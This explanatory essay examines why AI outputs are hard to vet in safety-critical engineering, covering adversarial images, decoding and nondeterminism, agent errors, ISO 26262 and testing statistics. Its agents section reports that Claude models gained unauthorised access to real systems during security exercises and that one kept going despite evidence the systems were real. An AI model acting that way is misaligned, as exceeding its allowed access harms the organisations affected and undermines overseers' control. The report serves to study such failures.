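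Invisible changes can have such an effect because they add up across many pixels. An image may contain 100,000 pixels, each of which contributes a little to the score for each possible answer. An attacker works out which way to nudge each pixel to raise the score for the wrong answer. If each nudge adds only 0.001, together they add 100. Random specks of dirt rarely do this, because they raise the score in some places and lower it in others. Real networks are more complicated than a simple sum, but many small changes in a chosen direction can add up in them too.

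Engineering guidelines class such attacks as security problems and natural disturbances as safety problems. The distinction helps in deciding who should respond, but in both cases training did not determine what the function should output for the resulting picture.

### Language models

A language model receives text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text includes the user's question, the operator's instructions and anything else the system has added. The model uses this text to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A program called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position.

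Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate one such step with a customer-service system that has received the words "refund order please". To keep the example small, they allow only four possible tokens, each of which stands for a whole command. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

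where the sum runs over all the tokens and *T* is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

| Possible next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 1 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
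| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 1, this system denies about one request in fifty while working exactly as built. At a temperature of 2, it denies about one in thirteen.

A model can give answers nobody foresaw because such choices can be combined in so many ways. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each of 50 positions, there are 100,000<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>250</sup>, possible strings. Nearly all are gibberish that the model will practically never produce, so the figure overstates what a reviewer would need to read. But even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, strings. Each would be only a short paragraph, but a reviewer who read one per second would need more than 35 million years. Developers therefore learn what a model can do by trying it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026)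 write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than define them beforehand.

A model's answers to the same request can still vary at temperature zero, where the decoder always picks the token with the highest score. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, ending with the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the model was continuing a different text after each one.

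Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size. The number of other people using the service can therefore alter the last digits of a token's score, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

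*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also traces the variation to rounding, but it attributes the changing order of addition to many processors working in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same multiplication on the same processors gave identical results 1,000 times in a row, and that a server gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same batch. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size along with the number and type of processors, so their measurements fit both explanations.

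Their results show that tiny numerical differences can change a model's answers. A small reasoning model attempted the same competition mathematics problems on twelve different set-ups, always at temperature zero. With the commonly used 16-bit number format, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. With a more precise 32-bit format, the share did not vary. Reasoning models are more affected than others because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the outputs can diverge at any near-tie between possible next tokens.

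Operators can get repeatable output if they accept a slower service. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for another serving program. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still describes variation at temperature zero, both in commercial services and offline.

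### Agents

In an agent, a language model writes text that the surrounding software carries out as an action, such as a database query or a web search. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. Hydari and Iqbal point out that small differences in wording matter more here than in a chat. A query for "active" customers and one for "active" or "pending" customers are almost the same text, but they select different people, and every later step works from the resulting list.

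Errors can build up over a long task. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. An agent that tests its own work may do better, but one that treats an early mistake as fact may do worse, because that mistake makes others more likely. So the unforeseen answer can be a whole course of action, even if a reviewer would have accepted most of its steps.

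In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for an early conclusion to affect a great many actions.

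The models went wrong at different points. One spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Another correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Investigators showed individual results from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier steps. The copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system, which suggests that the earlier steps had affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

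A false belief only partly explains the model's actions. When investigators edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It still believes that none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, so both the set-up and the models contributed.

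Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise like this one, which gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. The company has since added one. In a simulated version of the case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

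### Good, harmful and misplaced answers

People use these methods largely because an answer that nobody foresaw may be better than anything the designers had in mind. It may also be unsafe, and how strange it looks is little help in telling which. NASA engineers have used evolutionary search to design small satellite antennas, and the strange, bent shapes it produced surprised them but worked well in tests. Feldt's braking controllers came from the same kind of search and surprised him just as much, but they would have been disastrous on a ship.

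A familiar answer can also be wrong if a system gives it in the wrong situation. Higham reproduces an example from the mathematician Tamara Kolda, in which ChatGPT was asked for a clock showing 2:40 and produced one showing 10:10, the time shown in most pictures of clocks on the internet. The picture looks normal and would be a good answer to a different request.

A check that rejects unusual answers would stop Feldt's controllers, but it would also reject the antennas and miss the clock. To catch the clock, a check has to compare the answer with the request, and to catch dieting advice like Tessa's, it also has to consider who is likely to be asking.

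## Which steps of vetting stop working

The level crossing now depends on a signal program, which engineers checked against a table of eight cases, and on a camera with a neural network, which reports obstacles to the program. If the engineers vet the network with the same steps, almost every step gives a different result.

| Question | Signal program | Camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a complete specification? | Yes, one sentence that covers all eight cases | No, only a general instruction ("report anything on the track") and a set of labelled pictures |
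| Does the behaviour trace to a requirement? | Yes, from each condition in the code to a requirement and a hazard | The network as a whole does, but the numbers inside it do not |
| What counts as a failure? | Any departure from the specification | A wrong output, although the developers expect some |
| Where does a fault sit? | In a line of code, the specification or the requirements | In the pictures, the network's structure or the training procedure |
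| What does a repair change? | The edited line and whatever depends on it | Possibly every number in the network |
| Does old evidence survive an update? | Much of it, for parts that the change cannot affect | Little of it, until the developers repeat the tests |

An expert system falls between the two. A reviewer can trace its conclusions to written rules, but those rules may have unintended gaps, as ONCOCIN's did.

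### Why "pedestrian" resists specification

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers specify each component completely and check each stage of the design against the one before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what happens when developers train a component instead of programming it, with pedestrian recognition as one example.

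Defining a pedestrian as a person travelling on foot leaves out a wheelchair user, a child in a pushchair and a man who has fallen over. An engineer can add these cases, but must then decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts. Even a perfect definition in words would not enable a program to recognise which patterns of pixels show a person. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture everyday categories like this one, and that people also need examples.

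Developers can still specify a good deal. They can state the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to the hazard of hitting one. They can list what the training pictures must include and check the collection against that list. They can also write partial rules. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, a program can discard any taller detection. This rule removes some false alarms, but it does not help when the network misses a pedestrian.

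Training examples cannot replace a specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a specification applies to every case that fits its words, and there may be infinitely many. "Red if there is an obstacle" applies to a fallen tree even if nobody on the project thought of trees. A training set gives the right answer only for the pictures in it. Training also does not check the network, because its purpose is to make the network's output match those answers.

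The dangerous cases also tend to be rare. Suppose 20 of 100,000 pictures show a person lying on the track. A network that misses all 20 and gets everything else right is 99.98% accurate.

The specification is missing more because of the task than because of machine learning. A hand-written program for recognising pedestrians would lack one too, which is partly why developers turned to learning. But the network that replaced the ACAS X table had something close to a complete specification, since the table gives the intended score for every entry. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest that the standard could require conventional programming wherever developers can fully specify a function, and relax the demand for a complete specification where a function depends on perception. In those cases they would require other protection around the learned component, because they doubt that better training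 data alone can make errors rare enough for the riskiest functions.

### Failures, faults and repairs

If the signal program shows green while the barrier is up and the switch reports it as up, the program has a fault, and one such event is enough to prove it. One missed pedestrian is much weaker evidence of a fault in a neural network, because learned components seldom get everything right even in tests, and engineers have to assume that they will sometimes fail. The developers may have done everything they planned and accepted an error rate that allows for such misses. They then have to argue about whether the misses are rare enough, using an uncertain estimate of how often they happen.

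A learned component fails in the same way as most other software, by giving a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues conclude that the standard's existing advice on analysing failures still applies. They also reject some supposedly new faults, such as a neuron that randomly changes its connections, which is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. Faults specific to machine learning lie in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set.

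One new source of harm involves no fault in the system. A driver who thinks the car is smarter than it is may stop watching the road, and long use of automation can erode the skill needed to take over. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defined a hazard as potential harm from "malfunctioning behaviour", which leaves out such cases, so Salay and colleagues asked for a wider definition.

The two kinds of software differ most in how they are repaired. Suppose the crossing's developers add snowy pictures after the January error and train the network again. Training can produce quite different sets of numbers, sometimes even from the same pictures, and two networks may behave much alike while having little in common inside. The retrained network may recognise the snow-covered car but miss something the old one caught, and nobody can find this out by reading the changes to its numbers.

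Evidence about conventional software can also stop applying when the software changes. Harper notes that a proof covers only one version of a program, so a changed design needs a new proof. But an engineer who edits one line of the signal program can work out which results the edit affects, while the network's developers have to run all their tests again. This may take little effort, since a computer can run the tests overnight, and it can recover much of their evidence about the network's behaviour. But what they had learned about the old network's inner workings may no longer apply.

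Engineers usually limit this problem by dividing a system into small parts. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, has no separate lane detector or route planner to examine. Researchers may find something like a lane detector inside it, but that structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network. In 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs.

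### What happens to the methods in ISO 26262

Part 6 of the standard deals with software and lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units of a program. Salay and colleagues asked whether developers could use each of these 34 on a learned unit inside an otherwise conventional system.

| Technique | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing values at the limits of the permitted range | Usable | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
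| Injecting faults on purpose | Usable | Engineers can break links or change numbers in a network |
| Walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together | Needs adapting | People cannot read a meaning in a network's numbers |
| Using each variable name for one purpose only | Does not apply | A learned model has nothing that corresponds to this rule |

About 40% of the techniques did not apply at all, but this figure overstates the lost protection in one respect. The rule about variable names, for example, keeps programmers from confusing themselves, and a network without such names loses nothing by ignoring it. Salay and colleagues say that Part 6 favours languages such as C and Java and obstructs other mature styles of programming. They would prefer the standard to state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of learned components could propose an equivalent. The figure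 also understates the loss in another respect, because the standard grades risk from A to D, and most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong to the lower grades.

Salay and Czarnecki later separated two causes that the 40% figure mixes: the lack of a specification, and the difficulty of understanding how a component works. They calculated a score for each cause at each grade of risk,

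*S* = Σ *C*(*m*) *R*(*m*) / Σ *R*(*m*)

where the sums run over the methods *m*. *R* is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, and *C* is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. The score is therefore the share of methods that survive, with the highly recommended ones counting double. The averages over the four grades are as follows. "Verification" here means checking a design or its code against the previous stage, for example by inspection, as opposed to running tests.

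| Condition | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot understand the component | 26% | 97% |

The network that replaced the ACAS X table belongs roughly in the second row. Its developers can test it against the table almost as they would test any program, but they lose three quarters of the verification methods, by weight. A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, so it can keep no more than 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what each method needs, and other engineers might classify some methods differently. But the pattern is plausible, because people need to understand a component to inspect it, but only need to know the right answer to test it.

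### Warnings from 1985 to 2000

Engineers had these concerns long before cars used neural networks. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the software for the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In the one on AI, he objects to programs that copy specialists' rules of thumb. In his experience, rules obtained by studying people were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers then added a rule whenever they met a case the old rules didn't handle, and ended up with a program they could neither understand well nor predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly organised conventional ones.

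Parnas offered little evidence. He cited a report that a well-known expert system for configuring VAX computers had become a "maintenance nightmare", but otherwise relied on programs he had examined himself. Tools like the one that checked ONCOCIN's rules address part of his complaint because they let developers look for gaps in the rules before a system is used. He also raised a harder problem for missile defence, which is that specialists can supply rules only for tasks they know how to do. He doubted that anybody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

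In 1989, a British working party chaired by Margaret Boden published *Benefits and risks of knowledge-based systems*, a book on expert systems. The working party's main fear was systems that act without a person's approval, and Hawkins (1990), in a review, describes a heavy emphasis on them, above all in the military. But Richard Thomas, reviewing the book in *Book reviews* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990), quotes the working party as "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous applications. Thomas wished that it had been able to rule out safety-critical applications.

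*Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) lists the ways an expert system can fail, according to the book. Its information may be wrong or its rules unreliable. The user may understand a term differently. People affected by a conclusion may not share the values behind it, and the program may go wrong on an unexpected input. Competent reviewers could look for most of these problems before use, but an unexpected input is by definition one they did not consider.

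Some systems displayed the chain of rules behind an answer. Nicholls (1990), in another review of the book, thought that few users would be able to judge such a chain and so vet the answer themselves, and that seeing the chain would only make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Safe expert systems*, John Fox (1990), who worked on medical AI, mentions growing concern about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He wanted a supervisor who could inspect a system's options, data and assumptions and overrule it. But he also criticised statistical decision procedures for coping badly with unanticipated events, and wanted systems that could recognise a new kind of decision and work out options for it. Such a system would give more answers that nobody had reviewed, so safety would depend heavily on the supervisor.

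Three years later Fox pointed out that hazard analysis, formal verification, testing and fault-tolerant design all rely on the designers to predict the circumstances in which people will use the system. He called this "unrealistic" because so many things can interact. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes that passage. It also quotes Blay Whitby, who in 1996 considered neural networks and evolved programs a much bigger safety problem than older AI. He wrote that developers could test such software on many cases and know that it worked, but typically could not know exactly how.

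Fox's warning applies to all software, while Whitby's concerns only some of it. Fox still thought the standard methods had some use for AI. In a 2014 interview, MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*, he said that HAZOP was probably good enough for robots that do simple household chores. He expected existing techniques to help with specialist systems in situations that designers could anticipate, but saw no convincing reason to think they would be sufficient for a system with general intelligence.

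The most practical advice came from an email discussion among safety engineers in autumn 2000. One of them, Ken Frith, asked how anyone could give assurance for a system that keeps changing itself as it learns. In Harper's summary, several participants answered that engineers who had to build AI into a safety-critical system should first try to redesign the system without it. If the customer refused, the engineers should isolate the AI or put an interlock of conventional parts around it. If no interlock was possible, they should withdraw from the project and cite their profession's code of practice.

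Harper offered this as advice for October 2000 and hoped that research would overtake it. He also showed that one of aviation's best-known safety targets rested on an assumption that automation was undermining. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. European guidance assumed that a new aircraft might have a hundred possible failure conditions that could cause an accident. To be no more dangerous than existing aircraft, each therefore had to have a probability below

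10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flying hour.

In the calculation, bad weather and wrong decisions fall in the other nine tenths because responding to the outside world counts as the pilot's job. Once a system issues commands on its own, it can make the kinds of mistake that used to count as human error. Harper thought it an open question whether anyone could ever show a failure rate of one in a billion hours for such behaviour.

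### Is the difference only one of degree?

Conventional software also causes accidents in situations nobody foresaw, such as Ariane 5's trajectory and the one-wheel landing in Warsaw. Leveson traces almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements. In a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, quoted in Olwen's *AI and safety* (2018), Rob Alexander remarks that the gap between the behaviour people want and the behaviour they get is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software.

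This objection is right about foresight. People often blame machine learning for difficulties that come from putting a system into an open world. *Safe AI* (2022) describes safety engineering as now facing both systems that learn and surroundings that are largely unpredictable. A hand-written program would face unpredictable surroundings too.

Even so, once somebody thinks of a situation, engineers can work out what a written rule would make the software do in it. Anyone who had asked what an A320 would do if only one main wheel carried weight could have found the answer in the braking logic, and then argued about whether it was the right one. Harper thinks it was, because braking with the weight unevenly spread could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. If the camera network's developers think of a snow-covered car, they still have to test the network on some snow-covered cars,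 and the results may not hold for the next one.

A more serious objection is that nobody fully understands large conventional systems either, as Parnas argued in the same essays in which he criticised AI. Even when programmers divide a system into small, clear modules, the modules can interact in more ways than a person can follow. Companies release software when they find new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and users learn to work around the errors that remain. Parnas wrote that the military software people relied on every day was "not likely to be correct". MIRI similarly asks whether an AI system of 100,000 logical rules would really be easier to understand than a probability model with 100,000 parts.

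On this point, AI and control software differ in degree. A reviewer who has read a tenth of a million-line program has not vetted most of its responses, and some of them will surprise its programmers. Those responses are unvetted by the definition used here, even though the program contains no AI.

The degree still matters because engineers have more ways to make conventional programs easier to vet. They can make the safety-critical part small enough for someone to read in full, and they can prove that code meets its specification. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, but by 2013 MIRI could list verified compilers, operating system kernels and parts of flight control systems. The objection therefore weakens as proof tools improve. Better tools help much less with the pedestrian detector, because someone first has to state what the proof should establish.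 Parnas made the same point about missile defence, arguing that a proof would be meaningless without a specification.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and rejects the idea that black-box software makes important decisions impossible to understand. The camera network is understandable in one sense, because an investigator could use its developers' records to decide whether they had been careless. But a reviewer may not be able to tell from the same records whether the network will report the next obstacle.

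A third objection comes from aviation. Harper notes that autopilots fit one definition of an intelligent system because they generate commands that no pilot has given. He asks what it implies about the autopilots already in service if nobody can certify intelligent systems. Adaptive controllers go further and adjust their own settings as they run. Salay and colleagues mention a survey of neural networks in high-assurance systems and detailed guidance on checking adaptive systems in aerospace, so engineers have not ruled out neural networks or adaptive systems.

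These examples show that working out outputs at run time, as a calculator does, doesn't by itself make a system unacceptable. Reviewers can approve a controller if they understand the rule by which it adjusts itself and the range in which that rule works. Parnas explains that this was easier with older, analog equipment because, within its normal range, a small change in the input always produced a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who had tested two nearby points therefore had good reason to trust the points between them. Harper's own research sought a similar assurance for robots, through proofs that a behaviour stays stable as long as outside disturbances stay within stated bounds.

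A few altered pixels can turn "not" into "now", as Higham's scan showed, so a correct answer from the pedestrian detector for one picture is little evidence that it will be right about another that looks the same. Reviewers need to be able to infer the responses they haven't seen from what they have checked. They can often do this for an autopilot, and they could do it for a neural controller with proven limits on its output, but for the pedestrian detector they have mainly the test results.

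## Why testing beforehand cannot cover generated answers

Engineers can test all eight answers of the signal program. A language model or a camera network can give too many answers to test them all, so testers try a sample. They can use a good sample to estimate how often the system fails, but the answers outside it remain unvetted.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence need this chance to be 5% or less, because a system that bad would then rarely produce a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

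*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

for small *p*. Conversely, *n* clean trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 answers, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Informal trials fall far short of this. Cass counted about one unhealthy message in a thousand during Tessa's last weekend. A tester who asked a chatbot with that failure rate 100 questions would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

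Running thirty thousand trials is practical for a chatbot, because a computer can generate the answers quickly and Tessa's reviewers read a comparable number of comments. But a service that gives a million answers a day and fails once in 10,000 still gives about a hundred bad answers daily, and the operator cannot tell from the test which ones they will be.

The trials also have to be free of failures. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", although in the simple calculation above a single failure raises it only from 30,000 to about 47,000. In practice, developers repair the system after a failure and then have to start counting again, because the repaired system is a different one.

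### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that these aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights in that time, each lasting about 90 minutes. The failure rate must therefore be no higher than about 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, the same target that Harper derived from accident statistics.

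To estimate how much testing this would take, they use the rule of thumb that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failing, if nobody knows anything else about it. The rule assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. Under that assumption, the chance is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is almost exactly one half when *n* is large.

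By this rule, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take more than a century, and it would give only an even chance. Meeting the stricter 95% bound would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

### What understanding the design adds

Airliners fly anyway because engineers examine the design and code before testing, which gives them some confidence that no dangerous fault remains. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method that starts with this confidence and revises it using test results. It is conservative because it assumes that a fault, if one exists, has whichever failure rate would make the prediction worst.

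Let *c* be the engineers' confidence that the system never fails, and *p* its hourly failure rate if they are wrong. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance that the next 10*n* hours will also be clean is

[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)<sup>11*n*</sup>] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The table gives the lowest value this formula can take for any *p*.

| Confidence before testing that the system never fails | Lowest chance that the next 10*n* hours are clean |
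|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| None | No guarantee |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the case in the first row. Engineers who are 95% confident in a design before testing and then see *n* hours without failure can expect about 10*n* more, so they need roughly a tenth of the testing. Most of that assurance comes from their initial confidence in the design.

They can further reduce the testing needed before deployment by deploying gradually. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing can support that year, and experience from the first year supports the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and experience, but accepts it when engineers have good reason for confidence from the start. Even then, early passengers bear a higher estimated risk than later ones.

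A learned component usually belongs in the last row. Its developers expect some errors, so they cannot claim any confidence that it never fails. They might claim that it fails less often than some limit, but they need a reason to believe this before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the usual reason, a thorough understanding of the design, is missing because developers arrive at the component's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its inner workings in detail. Earlier tests cannot replace that understanding, because they only add to the number of trials. If engineers can state what to prove, a proof that covers every input could supply the missing confidence.

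### When a test stands for real use

The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this sampling "a very demanding process" even for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Testers have to know how often each situation occurs and reproduce it accurately, and using the system at random does not achieve this.

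The sample can mislead, as in the case of the camera at the level crossing. Suppose its network judges 30,000 summer pictures correctly in the test. In real use, one picture in a hundred shows snow, and the network is wrong about half of those. It then fails on one picture in 200, 50 times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 30,000 in 20 minutes, and nearly all of them show the same empty track in the same light. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question to a chatbot have a similar weakness, because an error in one answer is likely to recur in the others.

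A test sample that matched real use at first can go out of date. People learn what a system can do and use it differently, or try to break it, as many of Tessa's visitors did on its last weekend. The equipment can change as well. A program may slow down or fail after weeks of continuous running because of accumulated data, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to look for such effects before assuming that the future will resemble the past.

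Updates also limit what testing can show, because failure-free trials of an old version provide little evidence about a retrained one. If a company replaces its model every month and each version handles 300,000 cases, a version that runs without failure can be shown at best to fail less than once in 100,000 cases. Developers can rerun a fixed set of test cases on every version, but if they use the failures to improve the next one, the set gradually becomes training material, and a good score on it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle new cases.

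### Deciding which answers were right

A test also needs a test oracle, which is a means of judging whether each output is right. For the signal program, the oracle is the table of eight cases. For a generated answer, it may be an expert, an answer key or another program, and any of these can be wrong.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 unpublished research problems with known answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best of the five AI agents tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the company's Codex software, answered 49 correctly when it could search the web. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the key. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, all the disputed answers proved right.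 A later check showed that two questions left a choice of convention open, so the team changed the key to accept each convention the agents had used.

A formula can be written correctly in many ways, so the team gave values for the symbols and asked for numerical answers, which a program can compare. They decided against using a language model to grade the answers because it would have added its own errors.

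The corrections came to light because the agent's answers and the answer key disagreed. This comparison cannot catch a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. Such a match was unlikely to happen by chance here because the numbers were hard to guess, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an agent's answer and the key could in principle contain the same mistake.

Comparing numbers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics research problems, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an argument is valid. An agent that reaches the right number by a faulty argument may use the same argument on the next problem and get the wrong answer.

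Reviewers' mistakes limit what even a very large test can show. If reviewers misjudge one answer in a thousand, they will misjudge about 30 in a test of 30,000. A system that fails once in 10,000 answers would fail about three times in that test, so the reviewers' mistakes would outnumber the failures by about ten to one. Physicists could settle their disputes by redoing the calculation, but competent reviewers may go on disagreeing about whether a remark about food is acceptable on an eating disorders website, because that is a matter of judgement.

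### Why code coverage says little about a network

In conventional software, engineers can find some of what their tests missed. Coverage tools record which lines of a program ran during the tests and which way each decision went. At the crossing, a coverage tool would show that the eight cases never ran some lines, and an engineer who read those lines would find the hidden maintenance mode.

A neural network's program consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. Processing one picture of an empty track runs nearly every line, so code coverage approaches 100% before the network has been shown a train, a car or a pedestrian. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, notes that a learned component's behaviour comes from data and not from instructions. The faults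 that matter are therefore in the numbers the program multiplies by, and every test uses almost all of those numbers.

Testers can instead count how many of the network's units, the small calculations that make up its layers, have been active in at least one test. This shows whether the tests left any part of the network unused. But a network with 1,000 units that can each be active or inactive has 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, possible combinations. A few hundred pictures might activate every unit at least once and still try almost none of these combinations. The count also does not measure whether any output was right.

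### Whether a success repeats

When a program is repeatable, a tester needs to try each case only once. An AI agent may succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow, so a single success is weaker evidence.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent through the problems once with web search and once without. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems each time, but not the same 46. It solved one problem only without web access, because with access it repeatedly hit its output limit. It solved another only with access, because it made a small error in the other run. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 26 problems without web access and 21 with it. Most of the gap came from one early sign error that spread through a linked set of problems. The two runs were not exact repeats, because the agents had different tools, so the results show that individual successes can be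 fragile but do not measure how fragile.

GPT-6 Astra's 98% score could mean that it always solves 49 of the 50 problems and never solves the other one, in which case an operator could learn which kind of problem not to give it. It could also mean that Astra has a 98% chance on each problem, in which case any problem might go wrong and only about 82% would be solved correctly ten times in a row. One run is not enough to tell which is true. No agent solved the problem that Astra missed, with or without the web, which suggests a consistent weakness. But without the web, Astra missed three others, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible.

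A single test can easily miss harmful behaviour. A tester who ran Anthropic's simulated security incident only once would have had about a 20% chance of seeing nothing severe from Claude Mythos 5, and about a 70% chance with the newer models.

### What Waymo's miles show

Driverless cars are a good test of these limits because one company has published both its mileage and its crashes. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse.

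By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, and counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. The table converts Waymo's published rates into approximate numbers of crashes. The human figure for fatal crashes uses the national rate of 10 per billion miles.

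| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Serious injury or death, Atlanta only | 1.9 | 0 |
| Fatal | 2.7 | Not published separately |

The first row gives Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the data include so many crashes. The human figure includes a correction for the roughly one in three injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters.

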